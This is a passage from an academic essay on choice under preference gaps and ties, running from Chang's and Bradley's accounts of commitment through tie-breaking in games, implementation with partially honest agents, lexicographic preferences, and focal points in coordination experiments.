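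The swapped-contract test from the tenant's case supports Chang up to a point. If a clerical error sends the graduate to law school after she has committed to philosophy, she has a reason to get the mistake corrected, which she would not have if she had merely picked philosophy. But this difference arises after the choice. Chang's account doesn't explain why the graduate commits to excitement *rather than* security, and at that moment committing seems as arbitrary as picking.

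Perhaps the agent doesn't need to create a reason. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay considers someone who likes vanilla and detests chocolate. Even if neither flavour is objectively better, it seems rational for her to take the vanilla. Kay thinks her liking is more than a tie-breaker like a coin toss, because it draws her towards the vanilla. He proposes that when an agent can't decide by judging what she has most reason to do, she may rationally choose what she favours, although favouring it is not a reason. On this view, a graduate who felt drawn to philosophy could follow that feeling without treating it as authoritative. If she feels drawn to neither career, Kay's proposal doesn't help her choose.

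### Why further values can lead in circles

An agent can safely use a secondary preference to break ties, but using one to fill gaps can create a cycle of preferences. Suppose the graduate takes the job with the shorter commute whenever pay and excitement leave her without a preference. The original law job is 20 minutes away, the philosophy job 30, and the better-paid law job 40. Because of the commute, she takes the original law job over philosophy and philosophy over the better-paid law job. But she prefers the better-paid law job to the original one because of the pay. Whichever job she has, she would rather take another.

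Ties don't produce such circles. If law and philosophy were exactly tied on the primary ranking, the better-paid law job would beat both on that ranking, and the commute would matter only in choosing between the other two. A value used to fill gaps has to fit the preferences the agent already has. The agent can ensure this by using a single weighting, such as 45 percent for security, in every comparison. But this removes the gap, and the raise may then affect the choice.

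### Fifty dollars in the wrong box

Gaps can also cost an agent money when she chooses more than once. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* examines a puzzle due to Brian Hedden, in which box A holds tickets for a safari and box B holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. The agent has a preference gap between the holidays, and $50 is too little to close it. On Monday she puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes one box with whatever is in it.

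On Monday neither box seems better, so she puts the $50 in box A. On Tuesday she can take box A, which holds the safari and the $50, or box B, which holds only the scuba holiday. She still prefers neither, and it seems that she may take box B. But then she gets the scuba holiday with no money, when she could have had it with $50 by putting the money in box B on Monday.

Suppose one way of completing her preferences makes the safari worth $200 more than scuba, and another makes it worth $200 less. If the less valuable holiday counts as 0, her four possible plans have the following values.

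| | If she completes them in favour of safari | If she completes them in favour of scuba |
|---|---|---|
| **Money in A, take A** | 250 | 50 |
| **Money in A, take B** | 0 | 200 |
| **Money in B, take B** | 50 | 250 |
| **Money in B, take A** | 200 | 0 |

On Monday, putting the money in A and taking B is worse than the third plan in both columns. By Tuesday that plan is no longer available. Each of the two remaining plans is better than the other in one column, so she no longer has her earlier reason to rule out box B.

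Bradley sees a conflict between three claims: that preferences can have gaps, that an agent may take any option as long as she prefers no other option to it, and that it is irrational to take box B. Some philosophers reject the first and require complete preferences. Hedden seems to reject the third. He holds that whether an act is rational depends only on the agent's present state of mind, and on Tuesday she is not giving up anything she prefers. Bradley thinks turning down free money is plainly irrational, so he looks for a rule to replace the second claim.

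One such rule is to make a plan on Monday and carry it out. If she plans to take the box with the money, the plan rules out box B on Tuesday. The philosopher Adam Elga objects that someone who was simply offered the same two boxes could take either, and that a difference in what is rational should come from a difference in present preferences. Under a second kind of rule, once she puts the money in A, she drops the ways of completing her preferences that would make doing so a mistake, so by Tuesday she prefers the safari with $50. This also prevents the loss, but Bradley thinks the change of mind is too large for one small act to cause. The rule would also forbid compromises that are never best. In the career example, a job that scored 5.9 on both weightings would come second on each, but some people might reasonably want it.

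Bradley's own solution restricts how she may pick without changing her preferences. Among the options that she prefers nothing else to, she should pick so that her choices over time fit together. Since she put the money in A, she should take A. He describes this as a commitment, but in a different sense from Chang's. She commits herself by putting the money in A, just as someone who asserts something is committed to its consequences. This requires no further act of will, and she may not notice it.

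A commitment in Chang's sense would not be enough to prevent the loss. If the agent commits to the safari, she has a reason to take box A on Tuesday. But Chang says commitments don't bind an agent in future and she can undo one the next moment. The agent could commit to the safari on Monday and to coral reefs on Tuesday. She could also put the money in A without committing to either holiday.

Bradley's rule is a consistency constraint, not a further value, at least in the sense of something that makes one holiday better than the other. Someone who comes to care more about reefs has a reason to choose scuba wherever the money is. Bradley's rule instead has the agent take the safari if the money is in A and scuba if it is in B. His case for the rule does appeal to a value, since agents who follow it don't forgo free money, but the agent already preferred more money to less. An agent could also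 care about consistency for its own sake. She might then pay to avoid an incoherent sequence of choices, and if she cared enough, she would *prefer* box A on Tuesday, so her preferences would settle the choice without the rule. Bradley's rule doesn't require her to care about consistency in this way. The rule also doesn't help her on Monday, when she has to put the money in one of the boxes but has made no earlier choice to be consistent with.

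## Games in which a player's own payoffs are equal

Ann and Ben each have a gift voucher that only the other can use. Each must either hand it over or throw it away, without knowing what the other will do. Neither loses anything by handing over a voucher, and neither benefits when the other receives one. If receiving a voucher is worth 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Ben: friendly | Ben: unfriendly |
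|---|---|---|
| **Ann: friendly** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: unfriendly** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ann's payoff depends only on what Ben does, and Ben's only on what Ann does. Neither can gain by changing their own action, so all four combinations of actions are Nash equilibria, and none is strict. Unlike in the file format game, Ann's options would still be tied if she knew Ben's choice. The only Pareto optimal outcome is for both to be friendly, but neither player's own payoff gives them a reason to be. *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) uses this game to study how players should act when their own payoffs don't distinguish their actions.

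### When Ben can respond to Ann

Now suppose Ann moves first and Ben sees what she did. He must choose a response to each of her two possible moves, so he has four possible plans. One of them, "tit for tat", is to be friendly exactly when Ann was.

| | Ben: tit for tat | Ben: the opposite | Ben: always friendly | Ben: always unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: friendly** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
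| **Ann: unfriendly** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ben's payoffs are the same in every column, but his plans are not equivalent, because Ann's best reply differs from column to column. If Ben plays tit for tat, she gets 1 by being friendly and 0 otherwise, so friendly play is her only best reply and Ben gets his voucher. If he does the opposite of what she did, her best reply is to be unfriendly, and he gets nothing. If he is always friendly, she gets 1 either way, and whether he gets a voucher depends on how she breaks her tie.

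Six of the eight combinations are equilibria. Ann is friendly and Ben plays tit-for-tat in one, and she is unfriendly and he does the opposite of what she did in another. The other four are all the combinations in which Ben ignores what Ann did. Backward induction, which solves a game by starting from the last move, gives a unique outcome when the players see every move and nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes. Here it rules out none of the six equilibria, because all of Ben's actions at the last move are equally good for him.

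Megiddo concludes that a tie a lone agent could break arbitrarily or at random needs more thought when other people are involved. If the tenant tosses a coin between two equal flats, nobody acts differently because of it. But if Ann expects Ben to toss a coin whatever she does, she always has an even chance of a voucher. Her options are then tied too, so she has no reason to be friendly, and Ben may end up with nothing.

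Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, describes a game in which one player goes left or right and an opponent then decides her payoff. He can give her 0 or 5 if she goes left, and 1, 2 or 3 if she goes right. He gets 0 whatever he does. She doesn't know how he will decide, and Le Roux suggests that he might toss a coin or phone a friend. Her best action depends on how he breaks ties, even though this makes no difference to his own payoff. If he breaks them in her favour, she should go left and get 5. If he breaks them against her, she should go right and get 1 instead of 0.

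### A second ranking drawn from other people's payoffs

Megiddo proposes that a player like Ben can break his ties with a secondary preference. If Ben reasons only from the description of the game, this preference has to come from the other players' utilities, since his own do not settle the choice. Megiddo calls one of Ben's best actions friendly to Ann if it is the best for her among all of his best actions. With more players, Ben could also compare how friendly each of them has been and break ties in favour of the friendlier one.

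When accused of assuming selfishness, game theorists usually reply that a utility function can include compassion, and Megiddo agrees. But if Ben's payoffs already include any compassion he has, his tie means that he doesn't care whether Ann gets a voucher, so it is unclear why he would be friendly. Megiddo answers that different sequences of moves can lead to outcomes with the same utility. Ben might not care whether Ann has a voucher but still want to treat her as she treated him, much as the hospital administrator cared about how a patient got the kidney.

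The game doesn't determine what the secondary preference should be. Someone who wanted to harm Ann could also use her utilities to choose, and Le Roux defines both kinds of player. A selfish-benevolent player considers his own payoff first and, if it is equal, prefers an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. A selfish-malevolent player breaks ties the opposite way. Benevolence of this sort can also leave some ties unbroken. Suppose three players could get (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 1) or (1, 2, 0). The player who gets 1 in every case will reject the last outcome out of benevolence, but has no preference between the other two, since each is better for a different person.

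Megiddo recommends tit for tat over always being friendly because it guarantees Ben a payoff of 1 if Ann is rational. That is a good reason for Ben to have this policy and for Ann to know about it, but it isn't a reason for him to follow the policy when his turn comes, because by then he either has a voucher or doesn't. He has no reason to abandon it either, so Ann can believe it more easily than a threat that would lower his own payoff if he carried it out.

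Ann only needs a correct belief about what Ben will do. If he returned favours out of habit, or because everyone in the office does, she would have the same reason to be friendly. So the game shows that Ben does better if people expect him to respond in kind, but not that he needs a further value for them to expect this.

In a longer version of the game, Ann can't influence Ben's first choice in this way. Ben first decides whether Ann gets an extra payoff of 1, and then they play the sequential game, with Ben using tit for tat at the end. Ann will be friendly in either case, so she gets 2 if he gave her the extra payoff and 1 if he didn't. Ben always gets 1, so he is tied at the start. Ann could threaten to be unfriendly if he withholds the extra payoff, but carrying out the threat would reduce her payoff by 1, so Megiddo doesn't consider it credible. Ben can break this tie arbitrarily, unless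 the game is part of a larger one in which Ann has already done something he wants to respond to.

Repeating the game can give a player a reason to choose one action over another, because the other player may respond in later rounds. Suppose Ann and Ben play the simultaneous game ten times and Ben uses tit for tat, which here means being friendly in the first round and then copying Ann's previous move. If Ann is always friendly, she gets 10. If she is never friendly, she gets only the 1 from the first round. In the tenth round, her own payoffs are still equal because Ben has no later round in which to respond.

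### Why tiny changes to the payoffs don't help

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can always remove ties by changing the payoffs very slightly. We can adjust each of Ben's payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount so that no two are equal, and he then has a single best action everywhere.

Megiddo objects that a change too small to matter to Ben directly can have a large effect on Ann, and through her on Ben. Suppose we add 0.001 to Ben's payoff whenever he treats Ann as she treated him. He will then play tit for tat, she will be friendly, and he will get 1.001. If we instead add 0.001 whenever he does the opposite, she will be unfriendly and he will get 0.001, which is 1 less even though the adjustment is the same size.

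Making the adjustments smaller doesn't help, because only their direction affects what Ben does. If the direction is random and Ann doesn't know it, she again has an even chance of a voucher whatever she does. Game theorists also use small changes in payoffs to test which equilibria survive them, but Megiddo objects to using them to make decisions.

### Honesty when it costs nothing

Economists have worked out how much a secondary preference can matter in mechanism design, the study of designing rules so that people with their own aims produce the outcome a planner wants. Suppose a landlady has a rule for choosing a kitchen's colour from the preferences of the three tenants who share it. The tenants know one another's preferences but she doesn't, so she needs a procedure in which they send her messages. She *implements* her rule in Nash equilibrium if, whatever the tenants' preferences, the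 equilibria of the procedure lead to exactly the colours the rule selects.

The economist Eric Maskin showed that she can do this only if her rule is monotonic. This means that if the rule selects blue for one set of preferences but not for another, some tenant who liked blue at least as much as some other colour under the first set likes it less than that colour under the second. If the tenants may have any preferences, and the rule always selects exactly one colour, it is monotonic only if it selects the same colour every time.

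In *Nash implementation with partially honest individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2012) changed one assumption by introducing partially honest people. A partially honest person strictly prefers a truthful message to a lie if, given what the others report, the truth leads to an outcome at least as good for that person. The person lies if a lie would lead to a better outcome. Dutta and Sen call this preference lexicographic.

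They proved that monotonicity is then unnecessary. Every rule that satisfies "no veto power" is implementable if there are at least three people, all of whom know everyone's preferences, and at least one is partially honest. The planner must know that such a person exists but needn't know who it is. No veto power means that if everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks an outcome at the top, the rule selects it.

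The proof uses a procedure in which each tenant reports everyone's preferences, names a colour, and writes down a positive whole number. If at least two of the three tenants report the same preferences and name the same colour, and the landlady's rule selects that colour for those preferences, she uses that colour. Otherwise, the tenant who wrote the highest number gets the colour they named.

Suppose all three tenants tell the same lie, which leads to a blue kitchen. No tenant can change the colour alone, since the other two still agree, so the lie would normally be an equilibrium. But a partially honest tenant prefers to tell the truth, because the kitchen will be blue either way. The procedure relies on such ties, which it creates deliberately so that a preference for honesty can break them. If the tenants don't all agree, at least two of them could get their favourite colour by writing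 a higher number. In an equilibrium they must already have it, and "no veto power" then ensures that the rule selects it.

Using whole numbers is a weakness because there is always a higher number to write. Dutta and Sen avoid this when there are at least three people, all partially honest, and the planner can, in effect, punish some people without affecting others. This requires a fixed outcome *w* such that, for any outcome *a* and any group, some outcome is exactly as good as *w* for the group's members and as good as *a* for everyone else, whatever their preferences. In an economy where people care only about their own goods, *w* could be that everyone gets nothing. Any rule that selects a single outcome is then implementable, and telling the truth is each person's only best action whatever the others report.

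Honesty helps less when there are only two people. Even if both are partially honest, no procedure implements a rule that always includes each person's favourite among the selected outcomes. If neither person is honest, and preferences are strict but otherwise unrestricted, the only Pareto efficient rules a planner can implement are dictatorial, meaning that one person always gets their favourite. If at least one person is partially honest, the planner can also implement some efficient rules that aren't dictatorial. For example, with five options, each person could strike out their two worst, and the rule could select whichever of the remaining options are Pareto optimal.

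In the larger groups, Dutta and Sen's main result also holds if one particular person is partially honest with some positive probability, however small, and everyone else is self-interested.

Other ways of breaking ties may help or hinder the planner. Kimya (2017), in *Nash implementation and tie-breaking rules*, finds that if she knows how people break ties, she may be able to implement more rules or fewer, depending on how they break them. It also matters whether concern for others only breaks ties or replaces self-interest. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain 2026) examines Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents together do the best they can for that player. In the voucher game, the only such equilibrium has both players friendly. But the paper shows that every rule a planner can implement in Berge equilibrium can also be implemented with self-interested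 players, and that some rules can be implemented only with self-interested players. If preferences are strict and otherwise unrestricted, any rule implementable in Berge equilibrium that avoids outcomes everyone would want to leave is dictatorial, for any number of people.

### A taste for simple strategies

Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1988 that a secondary preference for simplicity can rule out most of the equilibria in a repeated game. Hernández and Solan (2014) describe the result and its assumptions in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Two players repeat a game forever, and each chooses a machine to play it. A machine has finitely many internal states, each of which specifies an action. Its next state depends on its current state and the other player's last action. The players don't randomize over machines. Each player cares first about their own payoff over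 the whole game (either the long-run average or a total that discounts later rounds only slightly). Between machines that give the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. Without the taste for simplicity, Ann and Ben could get any average payoffs in equilibrium that some pattern of play produces, as long as each gets at least 1. On a graph, these payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). With the taste for simplicity, only the payoffs on two line segments remain, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and one from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

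These are the payoffs from "coordinated play", in which each action of one player always occurs with one particular action of the other. Ann and Ben might alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, for an average of 2 each. They might also take turns being the lone defector, which again averages 2 each. But if Ann always cooperates while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting, she averages 1.5 and he averages 3.5, which is in the area but on neither segment.

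This pattern can't be an equilibrium. Suppose Ann's machine has one state for the rounds in which Ben should cooperate and another for those in which he should defect. She cooperates in both, so she can merge the two states and have the machine use Ben's actions to track its place in the cycle. The merged machine might not detect it if Ben defected in the wrong round, but that makes no difference against the machine he is actually using. Ann prefers the merged machine because it gets her the same payoff with fewer states.

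The same preference makes it hard to maintain any threat. A state that the machine would enter only to punish a deviation is useless if nobody deviates, so a player who likes simplicity would remove it. In Abreu and Rubinstein's solution, both players begin with a long series of mutual defections. Their machines use the punishment states during this series, so neither player can remove them without losing payoff.

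### Putting the second ranking into the utility function

A natural reply is that if Ben cares about responding in kind, or Ann about simplicity, the utility function should have included that from the start, and then there would have been no tie. People make the same reply about fairness in bargaining.

The reply is correct when there are finitely many outcomes and no chance is involved. Let *u* be the primary utility and *v* a numerical measure of the secondary preference. Let *d* be the smallest difference between any two unequal values of *u*, and *R* the difference between the highest and lowest values of *v*. If ε is positive and smaller than *d*/*R*, then *u* + ε*v* ranks the outcomes exactly as the two levels do, because differences in ε*v* are always smaller than *d* and so affect the ranking only between outcomes with equal *u*.

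For example, suppose the tenant prefers higher floors, but only as a tie-breaker. Two of the flats she can choose have a utility of 40, and the third has a utility of 39.8 because it costs £10 a month more.

| | *u* | Floor | *u* + 0.02 × floor | *u* + 0.1 × floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat A** | 40 | 1 | 40.02 | 40.1 |
| **Flat B** | 40 | 4 | 40.08 | 40.4 |
| **Flat C** | 39.8 | 9 | 39.98 | 40.7 |

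Here *d* is 0.2 and *R* is 8, so any weight below 0.025 works. A weight of 0.02 keeps the right order, with B first and C last, but a weight of 0.1 puts C first, although she would never pay extra for a higher floor.

Ben's preference for responding in kind works the same way, as long as we count how Ann behaved as part of the outcome. Giving this preference a weight of 0.001 produces exactly the adjustment that made him play tit for tat. So Megiddo's own proposal can be written as a tiny change to the payoffs. It differs from the changes Megiddo rejects because something Ben cares about determines its direction.

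### Where this fails

No weight is small enough once the tenant must also rank gambles. Suppose flat D is on the first floor and has a utility of 50. The letting agent offers her a gamble that gives D with probability *p* and otherwise A. Its expected utility is 40 + 10*p*, compared with 40 for flat B. If floors are only a tie-breaker, she prefers the gamble to B whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is one in a billion.

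If floors have a weight of 0.02 in her utility function, the gamble is worth 40.02 + 10*p* and B is worth 40.08, so she takes the gamble only if *p* is above 0.006. In general, with a weight of ε, she takes it only if *p* is above 0.3ε. A smaller weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, so for every weight there are gambles on which the single function gives the wrong answer. If probabilities came only in, say, thousandths, a small enough weight would work, because differences in expected utility could not be arbitrarily small.

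The tenant's preferences violate the continuity axiom, though they satisfy the other three. She prefers D to B and B to A, so continuity requires some gamble between D and A to be exactly as good as B. But when *p*, the probability of D, is 0, the gamble is just A, which is worse than B, and at any higher *p* the gamble is better than B. No utility function therefore represents her preferences by its expected value, however it combines the two levels.

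Even without chance, infinitely many outcomes can cause the same problem. Suppose rent could be any real number of pounds. At each rent, a utility function would have to give a fourth-floor flat a higher number than an otherwise identical first-floor flat, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different rents couldn't overlap, because any difference in rent matters more than the floor. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contained. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

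Replacing a strict tie-breaker with a small weight sometimes makes little difference. Dutta and Sen describe related work by Hitoshi Matsushima in which everyone loses a little utility by lying and the planner can impose small fines. With three or more people, every rule that selects a single lottery over outcomes is then implementable, which is much like Dutta and Sen's own result.

In the game between machines, it can make a great difference. Hernández and Solan subtract a small cost for each state from a player's average payoff. If the players still can't randomize and the cost is small enough, coordinated play remains the only possibility. But if they can also randomize over machines, nearly all the lost equilibria return. Provided that the feasible payoffs above what each player can secure fill an area and not just a line, equilibria can come as close as one likes to any of them as the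 cost shrinks to zero. (What a player can secure here means the most that player can get if the opponent, without randomizing, tries to keep it as low as possible.)

These equilibria rely on machines that use some of their states for more than one purpose. An opponent with a huge machine could identify these states and profit slightly from knowing them. A player for whom simplicity is only a tie-breaker would use a million extra states to gain a cent, but a player whose payoff falls with each added state would not. Randomizing also adds some equilibria when states carry no penalty, at least in one of Hernández and Solan's examples. They don't know the full set of equilibria in that case, so it isn't clear how much of the change is due to the penalty alone.

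### Do levels of value differ in kind?

No single utility function can reproduce a strict two-level ranking of gambles, but this gives little support to the idea that some values belong to a separate level, because a strictly secondary preference has very little influence on an agent who is uncertain about anything. Suppose Ben thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Ann will notice him throwing the voucher away and reward his decisiveness with a prize worth 1, and no chance of a prize for handing it over. His actions are no longer tied, so if responding in kind is only his secondary preference, he will throw the voucher away even though Ann was friendly.

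Most people who care about returning favours would not do this. Their concern has at least a little weight, and a utility function can include it. This is a problem for Dacyn's idea of values that are not yet in the utility function. If those values are strictly secondary, they settle a choice only when expected utilities are exactly equal. If they can outweigh a small chance of a small gain, they compete with the agent's other aims and should have been in the utility function already.

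Someone could still accept the strict ranking and reject the continuity axiom. Friendliness also remains a higher-order value in one sense, whatever its weight, because Ben can't know which of his actions is friendly without knowing what Ann wants. Adding friendliness to his utility function doesn't change this.

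## Coordination games: several equilibria without tied payoffs

Ann and Ben have agreed to meet at noon, but neither can remember whether they said the station or the museum, and they can't contact each other. They like both places equally and care only about meeting. If meeting is worth 1 to each of them, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Ben: station | Ben: museum |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
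| **Ann: museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both going to the station is a strict equilibrium, because a player who went to the museum alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both going to the museum is a strict equilibrium for the same reason. A bonus of 0.001 was enough to give Ben a single best action in the voucher game, but a small bonus removes neither equilibrium here. Suppose Ann likes the station's coffee, so being there is worth an extra 0.1 to her whether or not Ben turns up. If Ben is at the museum, she still gets 1 by joining him and only 0.1 by going to the station. Both equilibria stay strict under any changes that move each payoff by less than ½, because a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 1 in the original game.

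If Ann thinks Ben will go to the station with probability *p*, the station is worth *p* to her and the museum 1 − *p*. She should go to the station if *p* is above ½ and to the museum if it is below, and the two are tied only if *p* is exactly ½. So, as in the file format game, she is missing a belief about what Ben will do, not a further value.

This weakens Dacyn's claim that values outside the utility function let agents act in such games. Ann's taste for coffee is such a value, and it barely helps her choose. With the extra 0.1, the station is better for her when *p* is above 0.45 instead of 0.5. If she is 60 percent sure that Ben will be at the museum, she will go there and do without the coffee.

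Her taste could matter much more if Ben knew about it. He might expect her at the station and go there himself, and if she expected that, meeting him would be a far better reason to go than the coffee. Ann should go to the station for the same reason even if she didn't love its coffee, as long as Ben believed she did and she knew that he believed it.

### Why payoffs alone cannot select a place

No rule can direct Ann and Ben to the station, or to the museum, if it uses only the payoffs and treats relabelled games alike. Let *F* be a rule that takes a game and returns one of its equilibria. Treating relabelled games alike means that renaming the actions changes the names in the rule's answer and nothing else. If a renaming σ turns game *G* into game *G*′, then

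*F*(*G*′) = σ(*F*(*G*)).

This requirement seems reasonable, because a rule that selected the station when the table was in English and the museum when it was in French would not be based on the payoffs.

Now let σ swap the names "station" and "museum" for both players. Each player still gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, so the new table is identical to the old one, and *G*′ = *G*. Therefore *F*(*G*) = σ(*F*(*G*)), so the swap must leave the selected equilibrium unchanged. But the swap turns "both at the station" into "both at the museum" and vice versa, so the rule can select neither of them.

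The rule can still select the game's third equilibrium, in which each player randomizes. If a player goes to the station with probability *q*, the swap changes this to 1 − *q*, and the two are equal only when *q* = ½. Ann and Ben would each toss a fair coin and meet half the time, for an expected payoff of ½. Both would prefer either of the other two equilibria, which the rule can't select.

The proof still applies after more values are added if the two places are also equal on those values. Suppose Ann and Ben care about equality and about each other's happiness as well as their own. Meeting at the station would make them exactly as equal and as happy as meeting at the museum, so the payoff table has the same symmetry once these values are included. A rule proposed by Leoneti and Prataviera (2020), in *Entropy-Norm space for geometric selection of strict Nash equilibria in n-person games*,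 has the same limitation. It scores each strict equilibrium on how evenly it spreads utility and on how large the utilities are, then selects the one closest to the best score on both. In their example, five students choose a holiday destination together, and the rule selects one of four strict equilibria with different payoffs (the students themselves chose another). But Leoneti and Prataviera acknowledge that the rule can't distinguish equilibria with the same two scores.

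Moral principles can leave the same problem. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, studies players who follow a rule inspired by Kant, under which each takes the action that would be best if everyone took it. In one of his games, two actions satisfy this rule, and both players get 5 if they choose the same one. If one player takes the first and the other takes the second, they get 1 and 2, the worst outcome in the game for both. Istrate also calculates that if *k* players choose at random among *r* equally good actions, and get nothing unless they all match, their expected payoff is smaller by a factor of *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. This factor is 2 for Ann and Ben, and 27 for four friends with three possible meeting places.

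### Focal points

People often do better than this because they use information that is not in the table. The economist Thomas Schelling described the best-known example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he asked what time they would go, nearly all said noon, so both answers are focal points.

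Each person in Schelling's example goes to Grand Central Station because it stands out, and because they expect the other person to notice this and to expect the same of them. Neither has to like the station. The symmetry proof no longer applies, because renaming the actions now changes something the players use. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) write that traditional game theory ignores the names of actions "by fiat". They add that Schelling also recognised focal points that come from the payoffs, from talking beforehand or from a shared history. If Ann and Ben have met at the station every week for a year, that precedent can make it a focal point, as fame does for Grand Central.

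Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people in such games match simply because they name what they like best and have similar tastes. They put the same questions to two groups. One group could give any answer they liked, while the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. When asked for a positive number, the first group most often wrote 7 (about 11 percent), and the second most often wrote 1 (40 percent). When asked for a colour, about 39 percent of the first group said blue, while 59 percent of the second said red. The people trying to match gave up what they would otherwise have picked for something they thought more likely to occur to both partners.

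Relatively few questions separated the two groups so clearly, and there is a simpler account of what the second group was doing. Each person may have guessed what a partner who was merely picking would say, and then said that. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in unfamiliar games, describes a later experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues that tested this by adding a third task, in which people earned money for correctly guessing what a picker had picked. If people coordinate only by guessing in this way, their answers in the guessing and coordination tasks should be similar. The results partly supported this account and partly supported the view that people look for a rule that would work well if both used it. The survey is cautious about the comparison because someone in a coordination game knows that their partner is trying to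 match them and isn't just picking.

### What a ten-cent difference does to a focal point

Schelling thought focal points should also work when the players would rather meet in different places, because "the need for agreement overrules the potential disagreement" and players have to accept whatever signal they happen to share. Crawford and colleagues found that even a very small conflict of interest can stop focal points from working.

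They began with unpaid pilots in Chicago, in which pairs chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When both players got 100 for meeting at either place, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower. They then raised one player's payoff for meeting at the AT&T Building to 101, and the other player's payoff for meeting at the Sears Tower to 101. Only about 60 percent chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would match about half the time instead of about four times in five.

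The paid experiments used the labels X and Y, and X stands out more. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives the percentages, which determine the chance that a random pair would match. Payoffs are in dollars, with player 1's first.

| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
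| 5, 5.10 | 5.10, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players matched less often than they would have by tossing coins, because most of them chose the option better for their partner and so ended up with different options. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option better for themselves, which also led to mismatches.

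Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a level-k model, in which each player responds to a simplified picture of the other. In the simplest picture, the other player doesn't think strategically and leans slightly towards whichever option pays them more. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose X, player 2's favourite, with probability 0.53. Choosing X is then worth 5 × 0.53 = 2.65 to player 1. If matching on Y pays 5.10, choosing Y is worth 5.10 × 0.47, or about 2.40, so player 1 chooses X. If matching on Y pays 6, choosing Y is worth 2.82, so player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 reasons the same way about Y, so the players fail to match in both cases.

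Higher stakes do not seem to restore the focal point when the players prefer different options. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 students choose between A and B, with different students in each version of the game. When both options paid the same, 83 percent chose A when the stake was £5 and 98 percent when it was £15. When matching on one letter paid one player £5 and the other £6, and matching on the other letter reversed the amounts, a random pair had a 50 percent chance of matching. The chance was also about 50 percent when the amounts were ten times smaller or three times larger.

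These players found it harder to coordinate than those with equal payoffs. The ten-cent difference is small, but it gives each player something besides the label to notice, so each has to guess which of the two their partner will go by. Fairness could make coordination harder or easier, depending on whether both players apply the same idea of it. Crawford (2009), in *First-Year M. Phil Experimental Economics Lectures, Hilary Term 2010*, describes shared ideas of fairness in bargaining experiments as coordinating principles, which play much the same role as Grand Central Station does for two people meeting in New York.

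### A risky action and a safe one

The two equilibria in the meeting game are equally good. In another well-known game, one equilibrium is better for both players but riskier to aim for. Ann and Ben each choose between a risky action, which has a high payoff only if the other also takes it, and a safe one.

| | Ben: risky | Ben: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: risky** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann: safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

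If both players take the risky action, a player who switches alone drops from 9 to 8. If both take the safe one, a player who switches alone drops from 7 to 0. So both outcomes are strict equilibria. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will take the risky action with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is 9*p* from the risky action and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p* from the safe one. The risky action is better when 9*p* > 7 + *p*, or *p* > 7/8. So she should play safe even if she is 85 percent sure that Ben will take the risky action.

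The symmetry proof does not rule out a selection here, because swapping the names of the actions would change the table. But two plausible principles based on the payoffs select different equilibria. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is better for every player, as the risky equilibrium is here, with 9 each instead of 7 each. One equilibrium *risk-dominates* another if it has the larger product of the two players' losses, where a player's loss is what they would lose by being the only one to leave it. The product is (9 − 8) × (9 − 8) = 1 for the risky equilibrium and (7 − 0) × (7 − 0) = 49 for the safe one, so the safe equilibrium risk-dominates. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action also has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. If Ann thinks this about Ben, the safe action is worth 7.5 to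 her and the risky action only 4.5.

The two principles often agree. In the earlier file format game, both players do better when they both use the new format, and the product of the losses is 4 for the new format and 1 for the old.

Robert Aumann, who introduced this game in 1990, argued that talking first should not help Ann and Ben coordinate. Suppose Ben says that he will take the risky action. If he will, he wants Ann to do the same, since he then gets 9 instead of 0. But if he is going to play safe, he still wants her to take the risky action, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. He has a reason to make the promise either way, so it gives Ann no information. In laboratory experiments, however, one-way written messages before the choice have produced a high rate of coordination on the better equilibrium, so people are apparently less suspicious than Aumann's argument implies.

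In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten put payoff dominance first and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance did not settle the choice. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead.

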